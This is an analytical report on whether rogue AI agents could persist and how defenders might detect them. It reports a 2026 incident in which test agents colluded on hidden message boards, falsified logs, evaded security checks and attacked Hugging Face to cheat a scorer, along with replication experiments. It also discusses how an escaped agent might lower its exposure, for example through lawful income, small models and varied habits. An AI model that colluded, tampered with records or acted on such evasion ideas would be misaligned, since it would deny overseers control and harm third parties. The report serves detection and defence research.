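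*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) tested whether agents could support themselves under easier conditions. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks, gave them long-term memories and internet access, and removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation. The agents had a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had written and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned independently.

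The $5 is weak evidence of the most an agent could earn, because these agents spent much of their time on music, essays and conversation. But they also had advantages that an escaped agent would lack, since the researchers created accounts for them and repaired failures, and nobody was hunting them. Masumori and colleagues attribute the poor earnings partly to the agents' design and partly to an internet built for humans, where sign-up checks stopped agents from acting on their own.

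How an agent earns money also affects how easy it is to detect. A commenter on *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, a forum post, suggested that an agent doing freelance work or running a software business would be much harder to detect than one committing crimes. Satisfied customers have no reason to call the police. However, Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking the highest income may drift towards crime if crime pays better. In that case, an agent that kept to lawful work would be giving up some income to lower its risk of detection.

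Running on chips exposes an agent to whoever owns or supplies them. When the debate resumed on LessWrong in 2026, sceptics argued that chips good enough for the best models are too valuable for their owners to neglect. An owner who could be earning money from the chips is likely to notice that someone else is using them, and can wipe the machines and start again. Others replied that many organisations still have very poor security, and that an agent using stolen compute would not have to earn enough to cover its costs. However, stealing compute also gives the owner a reason to investigate.

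An agent must also keep its systems working when software fails, accounts lapse and services change their rules. The *OpenLife* agents turned to people for some of this maintenance. Online services already let AI agents hire people for physical tasks, but those people could become informants. Human criminals who run AI agents face a similar tradeoff, because setting up or repairing the agents' systems themselves makes it easier for investigators to identify them.

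Finally, concealment takes work that earns nothing. Wijk's separate cells would each have to find their own income, maintain their own systems and learn about defenders for themselves. A human gang would struggle to duplicate so much work. AI agents could manage more of it, because labour is their most plentiful resource, but that labour always uses chip time.

### The footprint of one copy

The hardware that one copy needs depends mostly on the size of its model. In the 2024 discussion, Wijk made a rough estimate for a very large model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up 10 terabytes. He imagined them spread across 20 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 160 chips together hold 12.8 terabytes, enough for the parameters and some working space.

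A server of this kind uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 20 use roughly 200 kilowatts, not counting cooling. That is about as much as 160 average American homes. At $1 per chip per hour, a price Segerie used as an illustration, the chips would cost $3,840 a day, or about $1.4 million a year. The $5 that the *OpenLife* agent earned would pay for less than two minutes of their use.

One installation can run many agents, though, because the same loaded weights can handle many tasks at once. Wijk estimated that an installation might process about 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If each agent needed 50 tokens per second, 300 agents could share it. Growing from one agent to 300 would then require no more servers, but it would multiply the accounts, payments and messages that outsiders could notice. Growing beyond 300 would require another 160 chips.

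A smaller model or newer hardware changes these figures considerably. The table below applies the same method to other cases. It counts only the chips needed to hold the model and assumes each server runs at full load.

| Model size and chip | Memory for the weights | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters, H100 | 10 terabytes | 160 | about 200 kW |
| 10 trillion parameters, B200 | 10 terabytes | 72 | about 130 kW |
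| 1 trillion parameters, H100 | 1 terabyte | 16 | about 20 kW |
| 1 trillion parameters at half a byte each, H100 | 0.5 terabytes | 8 | about 10 kW |
| 26 billion parameters, H100 | 26 gigabytes | 1 | about 1 kW |

The B200, a later Nvidia chip, has more than twice the H100's memory. Using it cuts the number of chips by 55% but the power by only about 35%, because each B200 uses more electricity. Using a smaller model reduces both much more. Kimi K2, a model that anyone can download, has about 1 trillion parameters, and running it on the 16 chips in the table would cost $384 a day at $1 per chip per hour. One of the *OpenLife* agents used a local model with only 26 billion parameters, which fits on a single chip.

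Wijk thought it would be very hard to track down an installation by its power use. The calculation partly supports him, since a large supermarket can also use about 200 kilowatts. Defenders would learn more from the purchase or rental of 160 specialised chips than from the electricity bill. But the calculation also supports Ngo on growth. Ten installations of the largest model would need 1,600 chips and about $14 million a year, which an agent would have to keep earning or stealing without attracting attention.

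An agent could reduce its exposure by using a small model, but it would then be less capable than the models defending the systems it depends on. Small models are improving, so the hardware needed for a given level of ability should keep shrinking. In the 2026 discussion, sceptics expected defenders with the best models to find and fix the weaknesses that a smaller model could exploit. Their critics doubted that hospitals, factories and public services would find and fix theirs quickly. One security professional estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group for more than a few weeks.

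### Whether copies would be found together

Wijk's argument depends on defenders having to find each cell separately. In the earlier calculation, ten independent cells were worth 500 in total, but only 65 if finding one exposed them all. Correlated detection has a similar effect on the race between copying and takedown. If finding one copy leads defenders to m others on average, the agent persists only if

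λ_spawn > (1 + m) × λ_takedown.

If each copy makes a new one every 30 days and is removed after 60, the population stops growing when each discovery leads defenders to one extra copy, and shrinks when it leads them to two. Defenders would get the same results by finding the first copy in each discovery two or three times as fast, but that could be much harder.

There are good reasons to expect m to be high. All the copies start with the same weights, so they are likely to solve problems in similar ways and make similar mistakes. The developer would normally still have the original model, so defenders could study its behavior in a test environment before finding any escaped copy, which they cannot do with a human gang.

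Replication tests show that a model can keep repeating a mistake. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to keep a service running while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of it. The agents could succeed only by setting up a separate copy outside the process's reach. In 80% of its runs, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B launched more copies where the process was shutting them down and never set one up outside its reach. If many copies of an escaped agent shared such a habit, defenders who recognised it in one could look for it in the rest.

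Copies might also share money or information. Qu and colleagues describe several ways for copies to hold their funds. If copies share a wallet, one copy's profits can support another, but the wallet's payments link them all. Separate wallets remove that link, but a copy that runs out of money gets no help. The *OpenLife* agents built a system for vouching for one another's identities by signing records of each other's memories. They also designed a procedure that required them to agree that an agent's host had failed before an encrypted copy of that agent could move elsewhere. These systems were meant to make the group more resilient, but an investigator who examined one agent would also find a list of others.

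However, agents can become more distinct as they accumulate different memories. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily software could distinguish the six agents by what they wrote. For work the agents had started themselves, the score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stabilised well above its starting level. This suggests that agents with separate histories could develop different interests and routines, which would make it harder to find one by looking for another's habits.

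But the six agents used four families of model, so the experiment is weak evidence about copies of a single model. The measure was based on the content of the agents' writing, so it would have picked up differences in topic, such as essays versus music. When the agents talked to one another, they remained almost indistinguishable because they adopted a common style. An agent with distinctive habits may also be easier to recognise when it reappears elsewhere.

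Copies could reduce the similarity further by using different models or methods, but a solution found by one might no longer work for another, and some would have to use weaker models. Varying only their writing might not be enough, since shared timing and hosting still exposed the fake news network that Anthropic investigated.

### What replication tests have found

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into tasks: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models handled many of the technical steps but struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating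 on their own.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 18 of 21 model configurations made at least one copy, but only 7 ever completed the move to safety. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Runs with at least one copy | Runs that completed the move | Runs that exceeded three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
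| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters most for detection. Several models made far more copies than they needed, and some kept making them because they hadn't checked whether an earlier attempt had worked. An escaped agent that did this would use up its resources and draw the attention of whoever ran the machines. More capable models might avoid this mistake, which would make them more efficient and harder to detect.

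The experiment shows that models will use replication to complete a task and that many of them did so badly. It did not test whether the models could escape. They already had permission to start copies and instructions to keep the service available, so making copies was a reasonable way to do the job.

Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade Research found AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help. In another experiment, agents using small models from 2025 broke into other computers and installed themselves there. When a computer was too weak to run the model, the new agent relied on the machine it had come from. This let the agents spread to more machines, but it left a connection between them similar to the one between an infected device and a botnet's command server.

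These results are already dated. The models in the replication table come from mid-2025 or earlier, and a test cited by Qu and colleagues, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, dates from October 2025. By early 2026, a team of Claude agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) with little human guidance. Later that year, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The failures of many models on technical steps in the replication tests are therefore poor evidence about what the best models can do now.

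Running a covert operation for months is harder than any of these tests. Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could carry out sophisticated hacking campaigns for weeks or months without supervision. According to one analysis, such systems will arrive between 2028 and 2030 if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven or eight months, and earlier if progress speeds up. The first ones would be unlikely to survive on their own after a loss of control, according to the same analysis, because they would have to support themselves and resist tampering while pursuing their own goals.

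Most of the *OpenLife* agents used strong models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Masumori and colleagues still found that a model that can solve an assigned problem is much weaker at finding the problems it must solve to survive. One agent accepted a login key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. If an escaped agent made the same mistake, the sender might be an investigator. The *OpenLife* agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact.

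## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed about detection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers study its records for six days: Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk and Greenblatt had both taken the threat from rogue agents seriously in the 2024 debate. The OpenAI agents had not fully escaped, because OpenAI was still running them and paying for their compute. But they worked together without permission for several days, so the case shows how such activity is discovered.

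The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Some tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some began using it as a message board.

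*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had worked out the expected answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have submitted the answers.

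### From the first message to containment

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first known message to other agents |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the package service; OpenAI finds a break-in and rebuilds the service |
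| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, a day after testing resumes |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from a Hugging Face server and later run their own commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
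| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the main model's family, found after the rest |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. One of its teams saw the message board more than six weeks earlier. In June, responders knew which test the suspicious activity came from, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In July they found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the messages' significance at the time.

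Hugging Face stopped an attacker it could not identify. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The AI agents had been inside for about two and a half days, over a weekend, before Hugging Face shut them out. It then changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

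On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating the second alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the account at the outside company and the address of an OpenAI server. The evidence needed to identify the attacker had therefore been split between the two companies for days.

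Detection came too late to prevent harm at Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for many internal systems. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a response the next working day could not have prevented most of the damage.

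Even OpenAI's much faster response on 19 July left the agents time to act. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from its cloud systems. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now applies to agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the June alert had already given responders a chance to intervene.

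### What volume and coordination gave away

The volume of the agents' traffic exposed them at least once. It crashed the package service on 4 July, and staff found the break-in while repairing the service. The Kimwolf botnet had earlier drawn attention in a similar way.

At Hugging Face, the agents were also very active. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Investigators recovered records of these actions from the agents' logs on a computer the agents had used for the attack. So much activity gave Hugging Face many signals to correlate, but the company still took days to respond.

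Yet the agents sent most of their 70,000 messages without OpenAI noticing the new board. Unusual requests to OpenAI's internal systems triggered the alert on 19 July. By then, most of the agents that had led the attack on Hugging Face had stopped running, but agents using a different model had found keys and code that the earlier ones left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Like the text files that could restore the clinic botnet, these written records let the activity continue after the agents that started it had stopped.

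Coordination made the agents more efficient. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it on the board. At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and the share soon rose above 90%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a long time to work.

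But the board also helped investigators identify almost all of its users. OpenAI searched its records for references to the board and found 1,196 transcripts of agents' work. Wijk and colleagues then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. By comparison, the records police seized from the darknet market Archetyp helped them identify only a small share of its sellers.

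This is the most complete form of correlated detection, but it depended on OpenAI having run the agents and kept their transcripts. Someone investigating agents on unfamiliar computers might find the messages but be unable to tell who wrote them.

The group also depended on a few coordinators. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped too, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs but do not know which. Because ordinary members also stopped, nobody can tell how much losing the coordinators contributed to the drop.

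The agents were much less likely to report the activity than members of a human conspiracy of the same size would be. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of them did so. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

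Workplace frauds are most often discovered through tips, but this group of 1,200 agents produced none. That supports the expectation that replacing people with AI removes potential informants, though the result might have been different if the agents had had an obvious way to report a problem. Their transcripts partly made up for the missing informants by recording what each agent had planned and why, but they helped only after somebody thought to read them.

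### Hiding from the scorer

The agents tried to conceal things, but mostly from an automated scorer they imagined. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Agents also often looked for ways around automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. They seldom considered whether a person might notice them.

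The two reports differ on how far the falsification went. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors rely on logs separate from those transcripts. More skilful tampering would have been harder for either team to find.

The incident is weak evidence about how easily defenders would find agents that prioritized concealment, because these agents wanted good test scores within a few days. An agent trying to stay hidden for months would have little reason to post under a consistent name on its developer's own servers. It would probably also communicate less, which would reduce its exposure but deprive it of many of the shared discoveries that made this attack possible.

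The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. In comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, some readers argued that this gave OpenAI too much control for the investigation to be called independent.

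The same readers objected to how the investigators read the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, or about $330 for each agent on the board. Large groups of agents may leave a great deal of evidence, but defenders need a lot of compute and a trustworthy model to make sense of it.

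Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

### Messages on public websites

According to Reuters, outside researchers said in September 2026 that thousands of agents, which they believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Anyone could read the messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how, within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher, was sharing other sites that the original report had not mentioned. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases.

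A volunteer group including Wiedermann-Möller has since linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Updates to the original report have added ten sites. Most of the volunteers' finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the activity still lacks independent confirmation.

If the links are right, this is good evidence that agents can share habits that let defenders use one group to find another. It also suggests that higher volume makes detection more likely, since the wiki that thousands of agents used came to light first, and people found many of the smaller sites only because they knew what to search for. But this method is better at finding agents that resemble the known ones. Any that used different names and phrases would be missing from the count, and research on human offenders has a similar selection problem.

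Volunteers could read the agents' posts on these sites but could not trace most of the new sites to a company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Axios does not report when the agents wrote the posts, so it is unclear how long they went unnoticed. On the German wiki, nobody discovered the activity in time to stop the agents from sharing answers. There is no sign that the agents tried to hide from human readers, and an abandoned site had few regular visitors who could have seen them.

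### Starting an unauthorised deployment and keeping it going

Before the July attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) had assessed a more serious possibility, that AI agents inside four AI companies could set up an unauthorised deployment, in which agents keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could probably start one but would probably not sustain it if the company was actively investigating.

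OpenAI's experience is broadly consistent with that judgement. On 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But the earlier investigation shows that the qualifier "actively" matters, because OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages again within three days after it rebuilt the package service on 6 July.

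The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI started these agents itself, so they never had to find their own compute or keep running after OpenAI ended a test. In the replication tests, many models struggled to set up lasting copies, so an unauthorised deployment might have failed for reasons unrelated to detection.

Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

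Logging only the cases that cause trouble would miss some unauthorised communication between agents, as OpenAI's records show. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents had occasionally communicated through improvised channels during training. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, became much more common as training went on.

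## Detecting covert AI operations

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the July attack only after they connected their separate investigations. Other covert AI operations could leave evidence in many more places, because an agent needs a model, chips, money, a network connection and somebody or something to act on, and a different company may supply each.

### Who can see what

AI providers have the most detailed view of an agent that uses a hosted model, but even their records may be incomplete. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, notes that some providers let business customers switch off all logging of requests and answers. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect its patients or clients, but it leaves investigators with no logs to examine. Where records exist,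 outsiders need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to read them.

Cloud companies know who pays for their chips, how many each customer rents and how heavily they are used. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a system as capable as the leading models needs at least eight to sixteen chips. Plenty of lawful start-ups rent that many, so the number alone is little help in identifying covert actors. Inspecting a customer's rented machine would provide more information but would expose private data. Chip sellers know even less, because they usually have no information about how the chips are used after the sale. American cloud companies may also hesitate to report suspicions. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), a sponsor of a bill introduced in June 2026 said that the companies needed "legal clarity" to do so.

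Banks and other payment firms can identify customers, monitor their payments and freeze their accounts. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that cryptocurrency removes most of this control because no bank has to approve a transfer. Payments usually remain visible on a public ledger, but under addresses instead of names. Control returns when somebody trades the currency for ordinary money or goods, if the exchange checks its customers, but some countries barely require these checks. Even a bank with full records sees only that a customer paid a cloud company, and privacy law restricts whom it can tell.

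Network operators can see which computers connect to each other, when and how often, though encryption hides the contents. Bollinger and colleagues consider connections to AI providers' servers the most reliable place to look for rogue agents, because a few cloud companies run most of the leading models. But they acknowledge that lawful software makes so many of these connections that only unusual volume or timing stands out. Most connection records are also private. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting an agent's unexpected connections or copies as low for outside researchers and high for those with regulatory access.

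Online platforms see accounts, posts and patterns of activity. They can study public posts freely but have less freedom to read private messages. Investigators noticed one agent because it had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. Bollinger and colleagues still give this kind of signal a low value, since an agent can easily imitate human hours. People can also be mistaken for agents. On a social network advertised as only for AI agents, later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

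Victims who notice an operation can provide evidence of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using an agent's contact with a victim to trace the agent's owner. An authority would place a distinctive marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read, such as a victim's reply to a romance scam. If the agent uses a hosted model, the marker should appear in the provider's records of one customer's requests. Searching for a single marker would intrude on other customers much less than reading their conversations. Victims can also report incidents to public databases, but Bollinger and colleagues found no mechanism that commits anyone to investigate those reports.

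How much each of these observers can see depends on where the model runs.

| Observer | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented chips | Open-weight model on the user's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests and answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud company or chip seller | Any servers rented for other work | Customer, payments and chip use | The original sale |
| Payment firm | Payments for the model | Payments for the chips | Payment for the original sale |
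| Network operator | Connections to the provider | Connections to the rented servers | The agent's connections to others |
| Platforms and victims | The agent's actions towards them | The agent's actions towards them | The agent's actions towards them |

Outsiders would have particular trouble detecting an agent that a company or ministry installed itself and that gradually exceeded its instructions. All of its access would be authorised, so its connections and payments might all look normal. Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching public records for consequences, such as a ministry buying from fewer and fewer suppliers, though human managers can produce the same pattern.

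### Finding rare targets

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to covert operations, and a test that catches 99% of covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. The test will flag 99 covert accounts and 9,999 lawful ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each flagged account, checking them all will take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

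The test is very accurate, but lawful accounts outnumber covert ones by about 10,000 to one. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is covert by 99, but they are still about 100 to one against. A second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the odds by 99 again.

| Tests an account must fail | Covert accounts flagged | Lawful accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
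|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Real signals are much weaker than this. Suppose each one appears in 80% of covert accounts and 10% of lawful ones. If an analyst investigates only accounts with five such signals, about three-quarters of those accounts will be covert, but the analyst will find only 33 of the 100 covert accounts. Investigators can catch more by adding up the evidence instead of requiring every signal, but they will also raise more false alarms.

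Independence between signals matters even more. A lawful company that automates its customer service could show high volume, activity at night and a rented server, so these are not three independent signs of a covert agent. If all three of the accurate tests in the table flag 1,000 such companies, the share of correct flags falls from 99% to about 9%. Signals from different observers, such as an odd payment and a victim's complaint, are less likely to share an innocent explanation.

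*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) applies the same principle inside organisations, where employees sometimes run AI agents without permission. Its open-source detector combines weak signals from a Windows computer, including which programs are running and which remote services they contact. It shows the evidence behind each finding, so an analyst can dismiss false alarms. An employer can install such a tool on its own computers, but nobody could lawfully install it on every computer.

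Investigators also get more accurate results when they start from a known case. Suppose 200 accounts share a payment method with a covert account that the provider has already found, and 20 of them are also covert. The original test would then flag about 20 covert accounts and two lawful ones, so over 90% of its flags would be correct. Correlated detection therefore helps defenders find related accounts and makes an imperfect test reliable.

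Public evidence can supply some of those first cases. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, examined more than 183,000 transcripts shared online between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues report that it found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people tend to share conversations that surprised them, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The number of incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, which could reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents or more interest in reporting them. None of these incidents involved an AI system operating independently in the wild.

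### When to act and against whom

A defender who finds part of an operation can stop it at once or watch it to find the rest. Police who secretly ran Hansa and ANOM learned far more than they would have by closing them immediately. With AI agents, the better choice depends heavily on how fast they spread.

Suppose there are ten copies of an escaped agent and defenders have found one. If they remove it at once, nine remain. If they watch it for ten days first, they can find and remove 80% of all the copies. At the rate assumed earlier, one new copy per existing copy every 30 days, there will be about 14 copies by then and about three will survive, so watching is clearly better. But if the copies double every day, there will be more than 10,000 after ten days, and about 2,000 will survive.

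Watching an agent without stopping it also lets the harm continue. OpenAI's responders allowed a suspicious test to go on in June, and agents from the same series of tests attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. One compromise is to cut off an agent's access to victims and new machines while preserving its records and watching what it tries to do. A company running the agent can do this much more easily than outsiders can.

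Defenders also have to choose between removing one operation and making all of them harder to run. After takedowns of botnets and darknet markets, business often moved to competitors because the demand remained. Fixing a weakness that many operators exploit, or checking the identity of every customer, affects competitors as well.

These measures also affect lawful users. A five-minute identity check for each of 1,000,000 accounts would take them about 83,000 hours in total. However, a lawful user would normally complete it once, while an operator who needs 5,000 accounts, as the largest campaigns against Anthropic did, would have to pass it 5,000 times. Such checks therefore mainly make it harder to run many accounts, and they do little against someone who needs only one.

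### Checks on compute and reporting of incidents

American banks already have to identify their customers, and the US government has been considering a similar rule for cloud computing since an executive order of January 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. According to a summary published by NYU, they would also have to report foreign transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious use.

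The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI cloud services had not taken effect as of March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress, dated 11 January 2026, would direct the department to require similar checks. The milder Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described further restrictions the government was planning.

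These proposals stem mainly from the fear that Chinese companies will rent chips they are not allowed to buy. They would work less well against rogue agents and small criminal groups. Covert operators usually need to run a model rather than train one, so they might never trigger a report about training. Checks on foreign customers would also miss anyone who appeared to be American. The proposals could still help investigators after an attack by linking a rented server to a verified name.

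California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These rules apply to developers, so they don't require a cloud company or victim to share evidence that the developer may lack. The threat reports that AI providers publish about their own customers are largely voluntary.

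*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments track compute, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes in its agenda shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and ways to identify agents so that others can trace their actions. These recommendations and research priorities have no legal force.

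### Warning levels

Governments also need to decide when scattered incidents add up to an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its operators did not intend
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
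- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradually drifting away from intended behaviour

The institute finds examples of all seven in experiments or actual use. It defines warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has failed and corrective measures do not work. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more indicators, show strategic concealment or cause measurable harm.

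A scale that separates tests from real use can be hard to apply when a test spreads beyond the test environment, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents coordinated without permission, falsified records and took credentials from another company, which suggests level 4.

A warning level is also of limited use unless reaching it triggers action. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should lead to an emergency response.

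### Plans for a loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different responses to accidents and adversaries. For accidents, such as automated systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends circuit-breakers, which stop a system automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. For an AI system that deliberately resists, he recommends escalating measures that officials authorise and maintain, because the system may adapt to each one.

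Defenders can take measures against an adversary at three levels of severity. The mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI access to compute, and the most severe measures extend to power supplies and factories. At each level, defenders contain the AI, then remove it, and only then restore services, because a surviving copy could start again.

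Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification, but defenders would need both to tell an accident from an adversary. An automatic shutdown followed by a quick restart could be the wrong response if a hostile agent were waiting for the restart.

Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, showed how much depends on knowing who is responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

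Before they knew this, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help to secure networks. Because they could hardly do both, they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

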